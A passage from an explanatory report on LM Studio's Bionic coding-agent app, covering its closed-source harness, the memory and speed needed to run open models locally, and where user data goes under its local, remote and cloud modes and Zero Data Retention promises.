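Some users in the same thread objected to Bionic being closed source. SOLAR_FIELDS thought it "weird" to keep a program closed and market it for "things that are open". Another, maxloh, saw no need for closed developer tools when open-source agents such as OpenCode already existed, and worried that a company might restrict access once it decided to charge.

Bionic users can download the model but can't read the harness's code. OpenAI does the opposite with the command-line version of Codex, publishing the harness's code but not offering its best models for download. Bionic combined with a fully open model such as K2-V2 would still fail the Open Source Initiative's test, because the definition applies to a whole system as well as to its parts.

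The best reply came from dofm, the user who was willing to pay for a closed program as long as open alternatives existed. In the same comment, dofm compared this to buying a Mac instead of using only Linux, and suggested that someone could make a living from "the BBEdit of LLM harnesses". BBEdit is a commercial Mac text editor that has been sold for decades.

The comparison works because a text editor doesn't own the files people write with it. If Element Labs closed or raised its prices, a Bionic user would still have the downloaded weights, the project folder and any AGENTS.md file, and could take them to another harness. Skills would move fairly easily too, since Codex and Claude Code use the same format. A user of a closed model depends on its maker for the model itself, which is much harder to replace than a harness.

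But the reply doesn't cover repairs. With the Inkling bug, Bionic users had to wait for Element Labs to release a fix. Users of an open-source harness could have fixed the faulty parser themselves or used someone else's fix. Being able to do this matters more in an agent harness than in a text editor, because new open models arrive constantly, each with its own format. People who would never edit a parser will care mainly about how quickly Element Labs responds.

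### Closed models in Bionic

By late November 2026, the Pro plan, the more expensive of the two paid plans, also included GPT Sol 6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. These are closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents compete with Bionic. Neither model appears in the release notes from mid-September to early December, so it isn't clear when LM Studio added them. LM Studio's Bionic guide, *Choose a Cloud, Local, or Remote Model*, still describes the cloud service as a place to run "the largest frontier open models".

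Version 1.2.1 separately added experimental support for outside services, which doesn't necessarily involve closed models. The launch-day commenter who asked for it wanted to use DeepSeek, whose models are open, through DeepSeek's own platform. But the connection accepts a "compatible" service whether or not anyone can download the weights behind it. One of the first fixes for outside models dealt with missing or misnamed inputs in tool calls, so models on outside services need compatibility work too.

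Bionic also offers closed models, so "made for open models" can't mean "only for open models". This also weakens the idea that its harness is specially suited to open models, since Element Labs evidently expects it to work well enough with GPT and Claude that people will pay to use them together. Offering closed models makes commercial sense because someone who mostly uses open models may want a closed one for an occasional hard task, and would otherwise have to keep a second agent.

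Bionic is still built around open models, as its slogan says. The free plan runs local models, the cheaper paid plan adds open models in the cloud, and only the Pro plan includes closed models. Most of the product would be unchanged if Element Labs removed GPT and Claude, but Bionic would lose its local mode without open models, because users can't download the weights of GPT Sol 6.1 or Claude Opus 5.5.

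## Running the model on the user's own computer

Few people own a computer that can run the largest open models. The memory must hold both the weights and the text the agent is working on, and the machine must process that text at a bearable speed. *M6 Mac mini vs M5 Pro vs M5 Max vs M5 Ultra* (Popular AI, 2026) advises Mac buyers to consider memory size before speed, because fast memory doesn't help if the model doesn't fit.

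### How much memory the weights need

A model's parameter count is the number of weights it contains. The memory they need, in bytes, is:

Memory for weights = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Many makers release weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with 27 billion parameters, such as Qwen3.8-27B, needs 54 GB. At 4 bits per weight it needs 13.5 GB, which a good laptop can hold.

Real memory use is higher than the formula gives. In *Improving LM Studio's MLX Engine for Agentic Workflows*, LM Studio (2026) measured 16.66 GB after loading a 4-bit version of the older Qwen3.6-27B. Compressed weights are stored with scaling factors, which in one common format raise the average to 4.5 bits per weight, or 15.2 GB in total. The rest is probably the engine's working memory and parts of the model kept at higher precision. It's sensible to add a fifth or a quarter to the formula's result.

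At 4 bits, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 1.4 TB, almost three times the memory of the largest Mac. Even much smaller models can be too big. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, takes up 493 GB at 4 bits. Inference needs extra memory, so the model doesn't fit on a 512 GB Mac Studio. Apple split it across four of them and got just over 36 tokens per second.

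Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it has many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A dense model, such as Qwen3.8-27B, uses all its weights for every token. Alibaba released a new mixture-of-experts model for local use, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* that it has about 35 billion main parameters but uses only about 3.8 billion per token. For each token, it picks 8 of its 256 experts, plus one that is always active.

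This makes the model faster but not smaller, because the next token may need any of the experts. The name can also mislead buyers. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion parameters, including about 20.5 billion in "n-gram embeddings", which are essentially lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model would take up 28.5 GB. Even so, RigBase's *Mac and MacBook local AI* (2026), a collection of speed measurements, includes a run on a 32 GB MacBook Pro. The software probably compresses the tables further or keeps them outside the memory that the graphics processor (GPU) uses.

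### What quantization costs in quality

With 4 bits, a weight can have only 16 different values. Quantization software therefore divides the weights into small groups, gives each group its own scale, and rounds every weight to the nearest value on that scale. The rounding makes the model slightly worse.

A common measure of the damage is perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a sample of real text. At 8 bits the loss is tiny. AtomGradient's *Apple Silicon LLM Inference* (2026) measured a 0.18% rise in perplexity. At 4 bits, the loss depends on the format. Ollama (2026), which makes a rival program for running local models, compared two formats on Gemma 4 12B. NVIDIA's NVFP4, whose scales follow the weights more closely, lost roughly half as much quality as the widely used Q4_K_M.

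Going much lower is a bad idea. At 1 bit, Qwen3.8-27B would need only 3.4 GB by the formula, but TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) calls its test of such a version "brain damage, measured".

Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so it may understate how much quantization harms an agent. One wrong character in a file path can make a tool call fail, even if the quantized model predicts the next word of a news article almost as well as the original. If a 4-bit model keeps making such mistakes, it's worth trying the same model at 6 or 8 bits before switching to another one.

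### The KV cache

The agent's text needs memory too. In each attention layer, the model computes two sets of numbers for every token, its keys and its values. To produce a new token, it compares that token with the keys of all earlier ones, and the result determines how much each earlier token's values count. The KV cache stores these numbers so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Its size is:

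KV cache = 2 × attention layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Each layer has several KV heads, each with its own key and value for every token. The head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

In Qwen's published configuration for Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, each with 4 KV heads of dimension 256. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, or 64 KiB. *How Much Mac Memory a 30B or 70B Local Model Needs* (Owen, 2026) gives the same figure. A session of 32,000 tokens therefore needs 2.1 GB, and the full window of 262,144 tokens needs 17.2 GB, more than the model's weights take up at 4 bits.

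The other 48 layers use Gated DeltaNet, which condenses everything the model has read into a fixed-size state. If all 64 layers used full attention, the cache would be four times as large. Owen calculates that the older Llama 3.3 70B needs 320 KiB per token, five times as much as Qwen3.8-27B, though it has less than three times as many parameters. When choosing a model for long agent sessions, cache size per token matters as well as download size.

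Quantization works on the cache too. In *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*, Shkolnikov (2026) stored it at 4 bits instead of 16, which cut its memory use by 72%. Across three models, the change in perplexity ranged from a 0.7% improvement, within measurement noise, to a 3.0% worsening. A laptop with 10.2 GB available for caches could hold 12 agents instead of 3, at 8,000 tokens each. The same arithmetic applies to Bionic's sub-sessions, since each needs cache space for its own conversation.

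### Reading speed and writing speed

An engine handles each request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the request and fills the KV cache. It can process many tokens at once, so the main limit is how fast the chip can calculate. In the second, called decode, it writes the reply one token at a time. It must fetch all the active weights from memory for every token, so the limit becomes memory bandwidth (how much data the chip can fetch per second).

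Newer hardware can speed up one stage much more than the other. In Apple's tests, a Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra chip produced its first token up to 4.6 times faster than one with an M3 Ultra, because the new chip has special hardware for multiplying matrices. But it wrote the rest of its response only 1.6 times faster, because its memory bandwidth rose less, from 819 GB to 1.2 TB per second.

Dividing the memory bandwidth by the size of the active weights gives a rough upper limit on writing speed. An M4 Pro laptop has a bandwidth of 273 GB per second, so it can write at most about 20 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter dense model at 4 bits. Qwen4-35B-A3B has only 1.9 GB of active weights, so its limit is above 140 tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models are also fast in practice. Willison reports in *23 posts tagged “lm-studio”* that he got 103 tokens per second from the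 35-billion-parameter version of Ornith-1.0 in LM Studio.

A model's writing speed matters most in a chat, where the questions are short. For an agent, reading often takes longer than writing, because the harness resends the whole conversation after every tool call. Ollama says a model can process the same context dozens of times in a single task.

The agent in the earlier example starts with 6,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, then reads eight files of 3,000 tokens each. Its requests grow from 6,000 tokens to 30,000 by the ninth. Ignoring the model's own output, the nine requests total 162,000 tokens, of which only 30,000 are new. Shkolnikov's 24 GB M4 Pro laptop processed about 260 input tokens per second with Gemma 3 12B. At that speed, processing every request from the beginning would take more than ten minutes, while processing each token only once would take less than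 two.

In Shkolnikov's measurements, the laptop took 172 seconds to begin answering a 32,000-token prompt without a saved cache. Loading the cache from disk cut that to 1.8 seconds.

### How LM Studio reuses the cache

To avoid reprocessing the same text, an engine keeps the cache from the last request. When a new request arrives, the engine compares its text with the previous request's from the beginning and reuses the cache up to the first difference. It has to recompute everything after that point because each token's keys and values also depend on the tokens before it.

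This is easy if each request only adds text to the end of the previous one. But the next request often leaves out the model's reasoning to save space, so the engine has to rewind the cache to where the reasoning began. If every layer uses full attention, the engine can just delete the newest entries.

This doesn't work with Gemma 4. Some of its layers keep the cache for the whole conversation, but others have a sliding window and keep only the most recent tokens. The window is 512 tokens in the small version that LM Studio uses as an example. Suppose the prompt has 6,000 tokens, the reasoning 2,000 and the answer 100. After the answer, the sliding-window layers hold only tokens 7,589 to 8,100. Continuing from token 6,000 would require the 512 tokens before that point, which these layers have already discarded.

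Qwen 3.5 and later Qwen models are hybrids, and their Gated DeltaNet layers cause the problem. These layers keep a fixed-size state that blends together everything the model has processed, so the engine can't remove the last 2,000 tokens from it. Unless the engine saved an earlier state, it has to process the text again from the beginning.

In June 2026, LM Studio solved this in version 1.8.5 of mlx-engine, its engine for Apple computers. Every 256 tokens, the engine copies the newest part of the cache and writes it to disk in the background. It can then remove older parts of the sliding-window cache from memory. When the next request arrives, the engine computes a key for each block of 256 tokens, checks which blocks are on disk, restores the longest match starting from the beginning of the request, and reads only the remaining text. In the Gemma example, the last saved point before token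 6,000 is token 5,888, so the engine rereads 112 tokens of the old prompt instead of all 6,000.

If the disk cache grows too large, the engine deletes the least recently used records. The cache is a single temporary file that disappears when the model is unloaded. This saves disk space, but someone who resumes a long session the next morning may have to wait while the model processes it all again.

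Ollama announced a similar system six days later. It saves the model's state where conversations branch, at intervals in long prompts, and just before each reply. By default, Qwen3.8 avoids some of the rewinding by keeping its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the next request usually continues from where the last one ended. But this fills the context window sooner, so compaction happens earlier.

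LM Studio tested its change with the 4-bit Qwen3.6-27B on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 36 GB of memory. Four short chats sent at the same time took 16.78 seconds in total, down from 37.60. Short chats have little to reuse, so most of this gain must have come from another improvement in the same version, which lets the engine process several requests together for models that can handle images. After four long prompts sent at once, the engine was using 1.18 GB more memory than before the test, compared with 6.47 GB more in the old version. When the engine received the same high-resolution image a second time, it took 6.88 seconds instead of 23.79. It restored 3,584 of the prompt's 3,729 tokens, exactly 14 blocks, and read the other 145.

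The company ran these tests itself on one machine, and none of them is a multi-step agent task. The image test comes closest, but it sends an identical prompt twice and asks for a one-token reply, which is about the best case for a cache. The four long prompts, totaling 32,876 tokens, took 277 seconds, only 11 seconds less than before, because a cache can't help with text the model is processing for the first time. A user who asks a local agent to look through a large folder will still have to wait.

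### The engines in Bionic

The llama.cpp engine works with the widest range of models and machines. It runs models in a single-file format called GGUF, and people convert most popular models to it soon after release. Bionic's versions of llama.cpp support NVIDIA and AMD graphics cards as well as Macs. In October, LM Studio added an experimental setting to Bionic that caches the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on the GPU. This could help people whose graphics card doesn't have enough memory for the whole model, but the company hasn't published any speeds.

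Apple's MLX is an open-source framework for machine learning on Macs with Apple chips. In these computers, the main processor and the GPU share memory, so a model doesn't have to fit in a separate graphics card's memory. LM Studio built mlx-engine on top of MLX.

Another engine, oMLX, also uses MLX but has a different developer and was designed for coding agents. *Local AI, no more waiting on your Mac* says that oMLX cuts the wait for the first token in long contexts from 30–90 seconds to less than 5 by saving every cache block to disk. LM Studio's engine now saves blocks to disk too, so the page's claim that LM Studio has to recompute the cache whenever the context changes partway through is out of date. oMLX still has one advantage, which is that its saved blocks survive a restart. Bionic added oMLX as an option for Macs on 29 October.

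The engine that runs a model can matter as much as the computer. Pedal Assist Coding's *You Got mlx-serve'd!* describes Qwen 3.8 as initially "good but slow" on a Mac Studio with 64 GB of memory. It estimates that, after a switch from Ollama to an engine called mlx-serve, the model did agentic coding at about a quarter of the speed of Claude Sonnet in Claude Code. The comparison didn't include Bionic, but Bionic users may see similar differences between engines.

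Splash is the most specialised of Bionic's engines. Park (2026) explains in *Splash*, a Korean account of its release, that the developer, Inco AI, rebuilds much of the engine for each model it supports. In September it supported only two. Because the size of the weights is fixed in advance, the engine can plan its memory use exactly. It also saves the state of Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers so that it can return to an earlier point. Splash needs a Mac with an M3 chip or newer and at least 36 GB of memory, though Inco AI recommends 48 GB.

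### Speculative decoding

On a Mac with an M5 Pro chip and 48 GB of memory, Inco AI measured 74 tokens per second from Qwen3.8-27B with a short prompt and 54 with a 32,000-token prompt. With the longer prompt already cached, the first token arrived after 282 milliseconds.

A speed of 74 tokens per second is about four times what the M5 Pro's memory bandwidth would allow if the weights were fetched once for every token. Owen estimates that the chip can write at most about 7 tokens per second with a 42.5 GB model, which implies a bandwidth of roughly 300 GB per second. Splash's copy of Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 16 GB, so the limit would be about 19 tokens per second.

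Splash gets around this limit with speculative decoding. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once. The main model accepts the predictions that match its own output until the first mismatch, which it replaces with its own token. If it accepts three predictions and adds one token, it produces four tokens while fetching its weights only once. The quality should stay the same because the main model determines every final token. Inco AI's result suggests that Splash averages about four tokens per pass with short prompts.

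Not every draft model helps this much. AtomGradient used a model with 0.8 billion parameters to draft for one with 9 billion and gained 25.7% in speed. It found that drafting speeds up generation only when the draft model is at least 2.5 times as fast as the main one. Inco AI trains a draft model for each main model, which should make its predictions more accurate. Some models, including Qwen3.8, can also draft their own tokens, using extra layers trained to predict several tokens ahead. Bionic extended its support for this method in September and added speculative decoding for MLX models in October.

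An outside test suggests that Splash is fast, but that long prompts still involve a wait. ANEMLL's *One model, two accelerators* (2026) compared version 1.7.0 with ANEMLL's own experimental engine on a Mac with an M6 chip. Splash processed 489 tokens per second with an 8,000-token prompt and 314 with a 96,000-token prompt, so the longer one would take about five minutes. It then generated 44.4 tokens per second. ANEMLL found that the two engines generated text at about the same speed, although as a competitor it might be expected to favour its own. Its engine processed prompts 24 to 40% faster by using the Neural Engine, a separate AI processor in Apple's chips, together with the GPU. Since 21 October, Bionic has had a setting to use the Neural Engine for prompt processing on supported models.

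### What 16, 24, 48 and 128 GB machines can run

The operating system and other programs also need memory. Shkolnikov sets aside 7 GB for them on a 24 GB Mac. On Macs with more memory, the limit is how much macOS lets the GPU use, which Owen puts at about 74 to 78% in recent versions. Users can raise this limit. The table uses these figures to estimate roughly what fits.

| Memory | Available for weights and cache | Suitable models at 4 bits |
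|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | About 9 GB | Up to about 9 billion parameters |
| 24 GB | About 17 GB | Up to about 20 billion parameters |
| 48 GB | About 37 GB | Dense models of about 30 billion parameters, mixture-of-experts models of about 35 billion |
| 128 GB | About 95 GB | Dense models of about 70 billion parameters, mixture-of-experts models of 120 billion or more |

A 16 GB computer can run a small agent, but memory for the context quickly runs short. In Shkolnikov's tests, Gemma 3 12B takes up 6.8 GB, which leaves room for only about 6,000 tokens of uncompressed cache. The instructions and tool descriptions in the earlier example would fill that on their own. A smaller model makes more sense here. Ecosyste.ms reproduces a list of recommended models for Rapid-MLX, another Mac engine, and the recommendation for a 16 GB MacBook Air is Qwen3.5-4B. A smaller model may do worse work, though,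 and in Bitdoze's test a very small one failed to write some files.

With 24 GB of memory, Gemma 3 12B is comfortable to use and leaves about 10 GB for its cache. Qwen3.8-27B would be a poor choice, because there would be room for only about 5,000 tokens of context if it used as much memory as its predecessor did in LM Studio's test. Owen considers 32 GB enough for 4-bit dense models of this size, with 26,000 to 128,000 tokens of context.

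On a PC with a 24 GB graphics card, the card's memory is separate from the memory that Windows or Linux uses. 88plug says its *Qwen3.6-27B-W4A16*, a 4-bit version of about 14 GB, can use its full 262,000-token window on such a card. The KV cache formula suggests that this requires a compressed cache. Users also have to keep everything on the card. Shkolnikov gives the bandwidth of NVIDIA's RTX 5090 as 1,792 GB per second for its own memory, but 64 GB per second for cache data held in the computer's main memory.

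Local agent work becomes much more practical with 48 GB of memory. Qwen3.8-27B fits at 4 bits with its full context window, or at 8 bits with a shorter one, and the machine meets Inco AI's recommendation for Splash. Mixture-of-experts models are faster. RigBase's *Apple M5 Max 48GB* (2026) lists 177 tokens per second for Ornith 1.5, a newer 35-billion-parameter version, with peak memory use of 24.93 GB. That result depends on speculative decoding and on the M5 Max, which has about twice the bandwidth of the M5 Pro.

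With 128 GB of memory, users can run models that are too large for almost any laptop with less. Qwen3.5-122B at 4 bits peaked at 73 GB in oMLX's test with a 32,000-token prompt. Users can also run DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of Bionic's cloud models, at home. It has 158 billion parameters, and the Rapid-MLX list gives speeds of 31 to 56 tokens per second. Qwen3.8 Flash-Next is at the limit of what 128 GB can hold. Its main network has 125 billion parameters, but Vultr lists another 55 billion in lookup tables and drafting layers. At 6 bits it peaked at 156 GB in RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB* (2026), and at 4 bits the weights alone would need about 90 GB. Kimi K3 is far too large, so nearly everyone who wants to use it in Bionic will have to send their requests to the cloud.

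## Where data goes, and what Zero Data Retention promises

Suppose someone keeps a confidential supply contract in a Bionic project and asks which clauses let the supplier raise its prices. The model needs the question and at least part of the contract to answer. Who else can read that text depends mainly on where the model runs.

### A local model

With a local model, the agent reads the contract from the project folder and passes its text to an engine on the same computer. The engine keeps the text in memory while it works, and LM Studio's Mac engine also writes the KV cache to a temporary file. Bionic then saves the conversation to disk. LM Studio (2026) promises in its privacy policy, last updated on 19 October, that none of the user's messages, chat histories or documents leave the device when the model is local.

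As before, only people with access to the computer can read the contract. But if the project folder syncs to an online storage service, that service also receives the contract and any memo Bionic saves next to it. Bionic isn't responsible for this, but it's easy to forget when choosing a local model for privacy.

The app still goes online for other reasons, though it doesn't send the contract when it does. When it checks for updates, LM Studio receives the app version and operating system, and the network that delivers the updates automatically adds the user's IP address. The company uses this information partly to learn what software and hardware its users have, so the check is a mild form of telemetry, though the policy says the app has none. When someone searches for a model, LM Studio receives the search in anonymised form and counts how popular it is. Bionic's release notes also mention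 downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. These downloads presumably reveal the requested file and the user's IP address to Hugging Face.

An account makes the user less anonymous. LM Studio's privacy policy for the Hub, its account service, lists email address, username, IP address, visit times and activity on the service among the data it collects (LM Studio, 2025). People who use only local models can avoid this, since LM Studio lists an account as a requirement for cloud models but not for local ones.

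### A model on the user's other machine

The user might ask the question on a laptop while a larger model runs on a desktop at home. LM Link connects the two. Both devices sign in to the same account, and LM Studio's server helps them find each other. They then open an encrypted connection using technology from Tailscale, a company that builds private networks. According to Tailscale's *LM Link* (2026), this works whatever network each device is on, and neither becomes reachable from the public internet. The Tailscale component runs inside the app and doesn't change the computer's network settings.

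The connection is encrypted end to end, so only the two devices can decrypt what passes between them. The laptop encrypts the question and the contract's text. The desktop decrypts them, runs the model, and encrypts the answer. The owner of a café's Wi-Fi network could see that the laptop was exchanging data but couldn't read it.

LM Studio's server handles discovery, configuration and the regular signals that show a device is still online. According to Tailscale, neither it nor LM Studio sees prompts, answers, model lists or hardware details. Kayden Fu, a product manager at LM Studio, said much the same in Dell's *LM Studio’s LM Link*, a blog post that recommends a Dell workstation. All three companies have an interest in the feature, so these accounts aren't independent, but they fit the design.

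LM Studio says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it creates a dedicated network for LM Link and takes "full control" of the access rules. Users therefore have to trust the company, rather than the encryption, to admit only their own devices. They also need to protect their account, because someone who steals the login might be able to link another computer. The thief shouldn't be able to decrypt traffic between the laptop and the desktop, but could gain access to the models on them.

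With a remote model, the conversation stays on the laptop, but the desktop has the contract in readable form while it works, so whoever administers the desktop could in principle read it. That hardly matters at home, but it might in an office where several people share a server. LM Studio also advertises LM Link for "cloud VMs", which are virtual computers rented in someone else's data centre. In that case the contract leaves the user's own hardware, and the hosting company controls the machine that decrypts it.

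### A whole agent on another device

Since 16 November, Bionic has been able to run the agent, as well as the model, on the other machine. The user chooses a device and a folder on it, gives the agent a task, and follows the work from the laptop. If the contract is already on the desktop, the agent can read it there. If it's on the laptop, the user can send it over LM Link, but that puts a second copy on the desktop, which may remain after the task ends.

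The conversation probably stays on the desktop too, because Bionic has to connect to that machine when the user opens a remote chat. LM Studio's assurance that conversations remain on the device in use applies to remote models, not to remote chats.

In the LM Link FAQ, LM Studio still promises that linked devices get no access to each other's files or operating systems. That's reasonable when one computer only shares its model with another, but it can't be true of remote agents, whose purpose is to work on files. Since 3 December, users have also been able to drag files from one computer to the other. LM Studio doesn't specify in the release notes whether Bionic's "Allow remote agent control" switch is off by default, so anyone who wants only to share a model should check.

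A remote agent doesn't necessarily use a local model. If the agent on the desktop uses a cloud model, the contract goes from the desktop to the cloud.

### Secure Cloud

When the user picks a cloud model, the harness still runs on the user's computer, but it sends the question and the contract text over the internet to a server that runs the model. The server needs the text in readable form. It returns the answer, and the agent continues.

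LM Studio's privacy policy lists outside "cloud model inference and search providers" among the companies that handle requests, but doesn't name them. At least one company besides Element Labs may therefore have the contract in readable form for a short time. The name Secure Cloud does suggest that LM Studio runs the servers itself, and LM Studio wrote of "our inference servers" when it added Kimi K3 in July.

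According to LM Studio's pricing page, all of Bionic's cloud inference is hosted in the United States. Many of the open models come from Chinese companies, but with US hosting, a question to Kimi K3 doesn't have to go to Moonshot, its developer. This is possible only because the model's weights are open, which lets LM Studio choose who runs it. If a European user asks a cloud model about a contract, the contract is sent to the United States. LM Studio describes itself as a "processor" of cloud requests under European data protection law, so the customer remains responsible for having a legal basis to send any personal data in the contract.

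The harness resends the conversation at every step, so it can send the contract many times while answering one question. If the agent reads the whole contract and then makes ten more calls to the model, the server receives the text ten times. The server also receives the contents of other files the agent opens, so it's worth considering everything in a folder before using a cloud model on it, not just the file you're asking about.

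Choosing a local model for one session may not keep all the work local. Bionic lets users select a separate model for images, and if that model runs in the cloud, Bionic could send a scanned contract there. Since 20 November, the agent has also been able to choose the model for a new chat. It's unclear from the release notes whether it needs permission to switch from a local model to a cloud one. Someone who must keep the contract on the device can sign out of LM Studio, because cloud models require an account.

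### What Zero Data Retention means

Zero Data Retention (ZDR) is a promise not to keep a request or its answer after the request is complete. The provider still receives the contract and processes it in readable form, but no copy should remain afterwards for an employee to read, a hacker to steal or a court to demand.

LM Studio promises not to retain users' data and not to train on it. The promise not to retain data is stronger, because a provider that never trains on requests could still store them for a month, and the contract would be at risk for that month.

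Encryption protects the contract only on its way to the server, where the provider decrypts it. To keep the text from any provider, the user has to run the model on their own hardware. In minimaxir's launch-day thread, commenter solarkraft found it odd to advertise ZDR for a program that runs on the user's computer ("well duh, it's a client????"). This is a fair point for local models, since there is no provider to retain anything, but the promise matters for cloud models and web search.

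Some data can remain even under a strict ZDR policy. Many hosts keep a session's KV cache in memory for a few minutes to reuse in the next step. A person couldn't simply read the cache, but it is derived from the contract and outlasts the request. LM Studio's policy doesn't mention caching. Although ZDR covers the content of the user's question, the company must still record how much each account uses because cloud models consume credits, and that record shows that the user asked something.

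### The privacy policy of October 2026

LM Studio's product pages promise Zero Data Retention (ZDR) without qualification. In the Kimi K3 announcement, the company applied it to "every cloud model we offer". The privacy policy is looser. It states that everyone who processes a request operates under "Zero Data Retention or substantially equivalent terms", but doesn't define "substantially equivalent".

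The phrase may cover only providers that use another name for the same terms. Other parts of the policy support this reading because they state, without exception, that providers don't retain data after the request completes. But the phrase could also allow a provider to keep a few requests to check for abuse. A business with contractual obligations should get a written answer from LM Studio about which providers it uses and whether any of them keep anything.

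The policy also lets the company disclose information when a court, government or regulator requires it, when a user has broken the law while using the service, or when the company consults lawyers on a matter that could affect it. If ZDR works as promised, the company has no stored contract to disclose, but it still has account details. A court might also order a company to start keeping certain requests, and no privacy policy can rule that out. If another company buys Element Labs, it may take over the information Element Labs holds. Element Labs can also change the policy after giving reasonable notice.

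The definitions don't make clear whether any of this covers Bionic. The policy applies to "LM Studio (the 'App')", which means the software defined in the desktop terms of service. In those terms, dated 23 August, LM Studio (2026) defines the software as whatever it offers under them, without naming Bionic. LM Studio's *Hub Cloud Services Terms and Conditions* (2026) define the software more narrowly as the LM Studio Desktop App, and the company calls Bionic a separate app.

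Still, the policy most likely covers Bionic. The policy has rules for cloud models, web search and Google connectors, and the connectors arrived in Bionic six weeks after the policy was last updated. In the launch post, LM Studio also promised ZDR to "all LM Studio Bionic users". Element Labs could remove the doubt by naming Bionic in the definition.

If a provider leaked the contract, the user could recover little from Element Labs. The desktop terms limit its total liability to 50 dollars, as far as the law allows. The Hub terms limit it to the greater of 50 dollars and the previous six months' fees, which comes to 600 dollars for someone on the 100-dollar monthly plan. A supplier whose prices became public could lose far more. Because the threat of damages from an individual user is small, the promise depends mostly on the company's reputation and its contracts with providers.

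### Web search with a local model

Suppose the user keeps the local model but turns on web search. To check whether the supplier's price increase is normal, the model might search for "Northgate Packaging 12% price increase 2027". The contract stays on the computer, but the search provider receives the supplier's name and a figure from a confidential document. If the agent uses the provider to extract a web page's text, the provider also learns which page it is.

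According to Burowski, the ZDR terms cover both search and extraction, so the provider shouldn't keep the query, but the query still leaves the computer. The user can avoid sending confidential details by leaving web search off for confidential work, or by looking up general facts in a separate session that has no access to the contract.

LM Studio's rules for web search are also inconsistent. Under the privacy policy, cloud processing happens "if and only if" someone buys cloud features and chooses to use them. But the free plan includes limited web search, so people who have bought nothing may be able to send searches to an outside provider. LM Studio's older instructions required users to set up billing first. The company presumably wants ZDR to apply to free searches too, but it should update the policy to match.

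### Outside tools and Google accounts

When the agent uses an outside MCP server, the company that runs the server receives whatever the model puts in the tool call. If the user connects a translation service and asks for a contract to be translated into French, the service receives the contract. LM Studio's ZDR agreements cover only its own providers, so the service's privacy policy applies to that data.

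Sometimes this reveals nothing new. In an example from Cloudflare, the agent connects a program that already runs on Cloudflare's servers to a database, a change Cloudflare would have to know about however the user made it. A tool server can also run on the user's own computer, and the data may then stay there, depending on how the developer wrote the server.

The Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar connectors work in a similar way. If the contract is in Google Drive, Google already has it. The agent's request brings a copy into the session, where a local model can read it without the text going to another company. With a cloud model, the text also goes to the inference provider. In its policy, LM Studio specifically extends ZDR to Google data in the model's context and promises that the company and its subprocessors will use the data only to answer the request.

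ZDR doesn't cover what the agent sends back to Google. Bionic can work with Gmail drafts, so a user might ask it to draft an email to a colleague summarizing the price clauses. Even if a local model writes the whole email, saving the draft in Gmail puts the summary on Google's servers.

### Closed models and outside accounts

The privacy promise is harder to keep for GPT Sol 6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, the closed models in the Pro plan, because LM Studio can't choose who hosts them. It has to send requests to the model's maker (OpenAI or Anthropic) or to a cloud company the maker has authorised, and the maker sets the conditions.

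OpenAI and Anthropic also use the term Zero Data Retention (ZDR), usually for an arrangement with approved business customers, because they otherwise keep requests for a limited time to check for misuse. These arrangements can have exceptions. The code editor Zed also resells access to closed models, and its *AI Privacy* page describes agreements that require ZDR except for models the provider has designated for "safety retention", such as those Anthropic calls Covered Models. Even if a company has a ZDR agreement, the provider may keep requests that the company's users send to those models.

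LM Studio's pricing page labels the two closed models "(ZDR)". If Anthropic counts Opus 5.5 as a Covered Model, that label is wrong unless LM Studio has better terms than Zed. The phrase "substantially equivalent terms" might be meant for such a case, but few users would consider storing their requests equivalent to not storing them. On launch day, Burowski called ZDR "a condition" of offering a service to users, but LM Studio was advertising only open models then, so his assurance doesn't settle whether the label is accurate. For the contract, an open model in Secure Cloud is the safer choice unless LM Studio explains what the label covers.

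Bionic has experimental support for models from outside services. When users connect it to one of these services, that service's terms apply. If someone connects it to DeepSeek's own platform, their contract is with DeepSeek, even though LM Studio also offers a DeepSeek model on servers in the United States.

### What a network test or an audit could show

Launch-day critics warned that an update could change what a closed-source app does with data, and the speed of Bionic's development makes that warning somewhat more credible. LM Studio released ten versions between 23 September and 3 December, about one a week. In that period it added remote agents, outside models and Google connectors, each of which created a new way for data to leave the computer. These features were announced and users can choose not to use them, so they aren't evidence of bad faith. But because of these changes, a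 test of the September version is weak evidence of how the December version handles data.

The simplest way to test whether a model runs locally is to download it, disconnect the computer from the internet, and ask Bionic about the contract. If Bionic answers, the model is running locally. The test doesn't show what the app sends when the connection returns.

To test that promise, a tester would record the computer's network traffic while using Bionic with a local model and web search turned off. Under the policy, the traffic should consist of small exchanges for updates and model searches. If the tester gave the agent a 50-megabyte folder of contracts and the app then uploaded a similar amount of data, the promise would be in serious doubt. A short extract would be harder to notice because the traffic is normally encrypted. The tester could try to decrypt it with a proxy, a program that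 sits between the app and the internet, and search for an unusual phrase planted in the contracts. LM Studio's terms forbid reverse engineering except where the law expressly allows it, but observing traffic on one's own computer is a different activity and probably doesn't break that rule.

A clean result would be good evidence about one version with one set of settings, but not about ZDR, because the user's computer can't detect whether a server deletes a request. To check that, an auditor would need access to the providers' systems to search for the text of requests in logs, backups, error reports and abuse checks. The auditor would also need to read the providers' contracts to learn what "substantially equivalent" allows. Many cloud companies commission security audits and share the reports with customers, but LM Studio doesn't name its providers in its policy, so Bionic users can't tell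 whose reports to request.

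## What the agent can change on a computer

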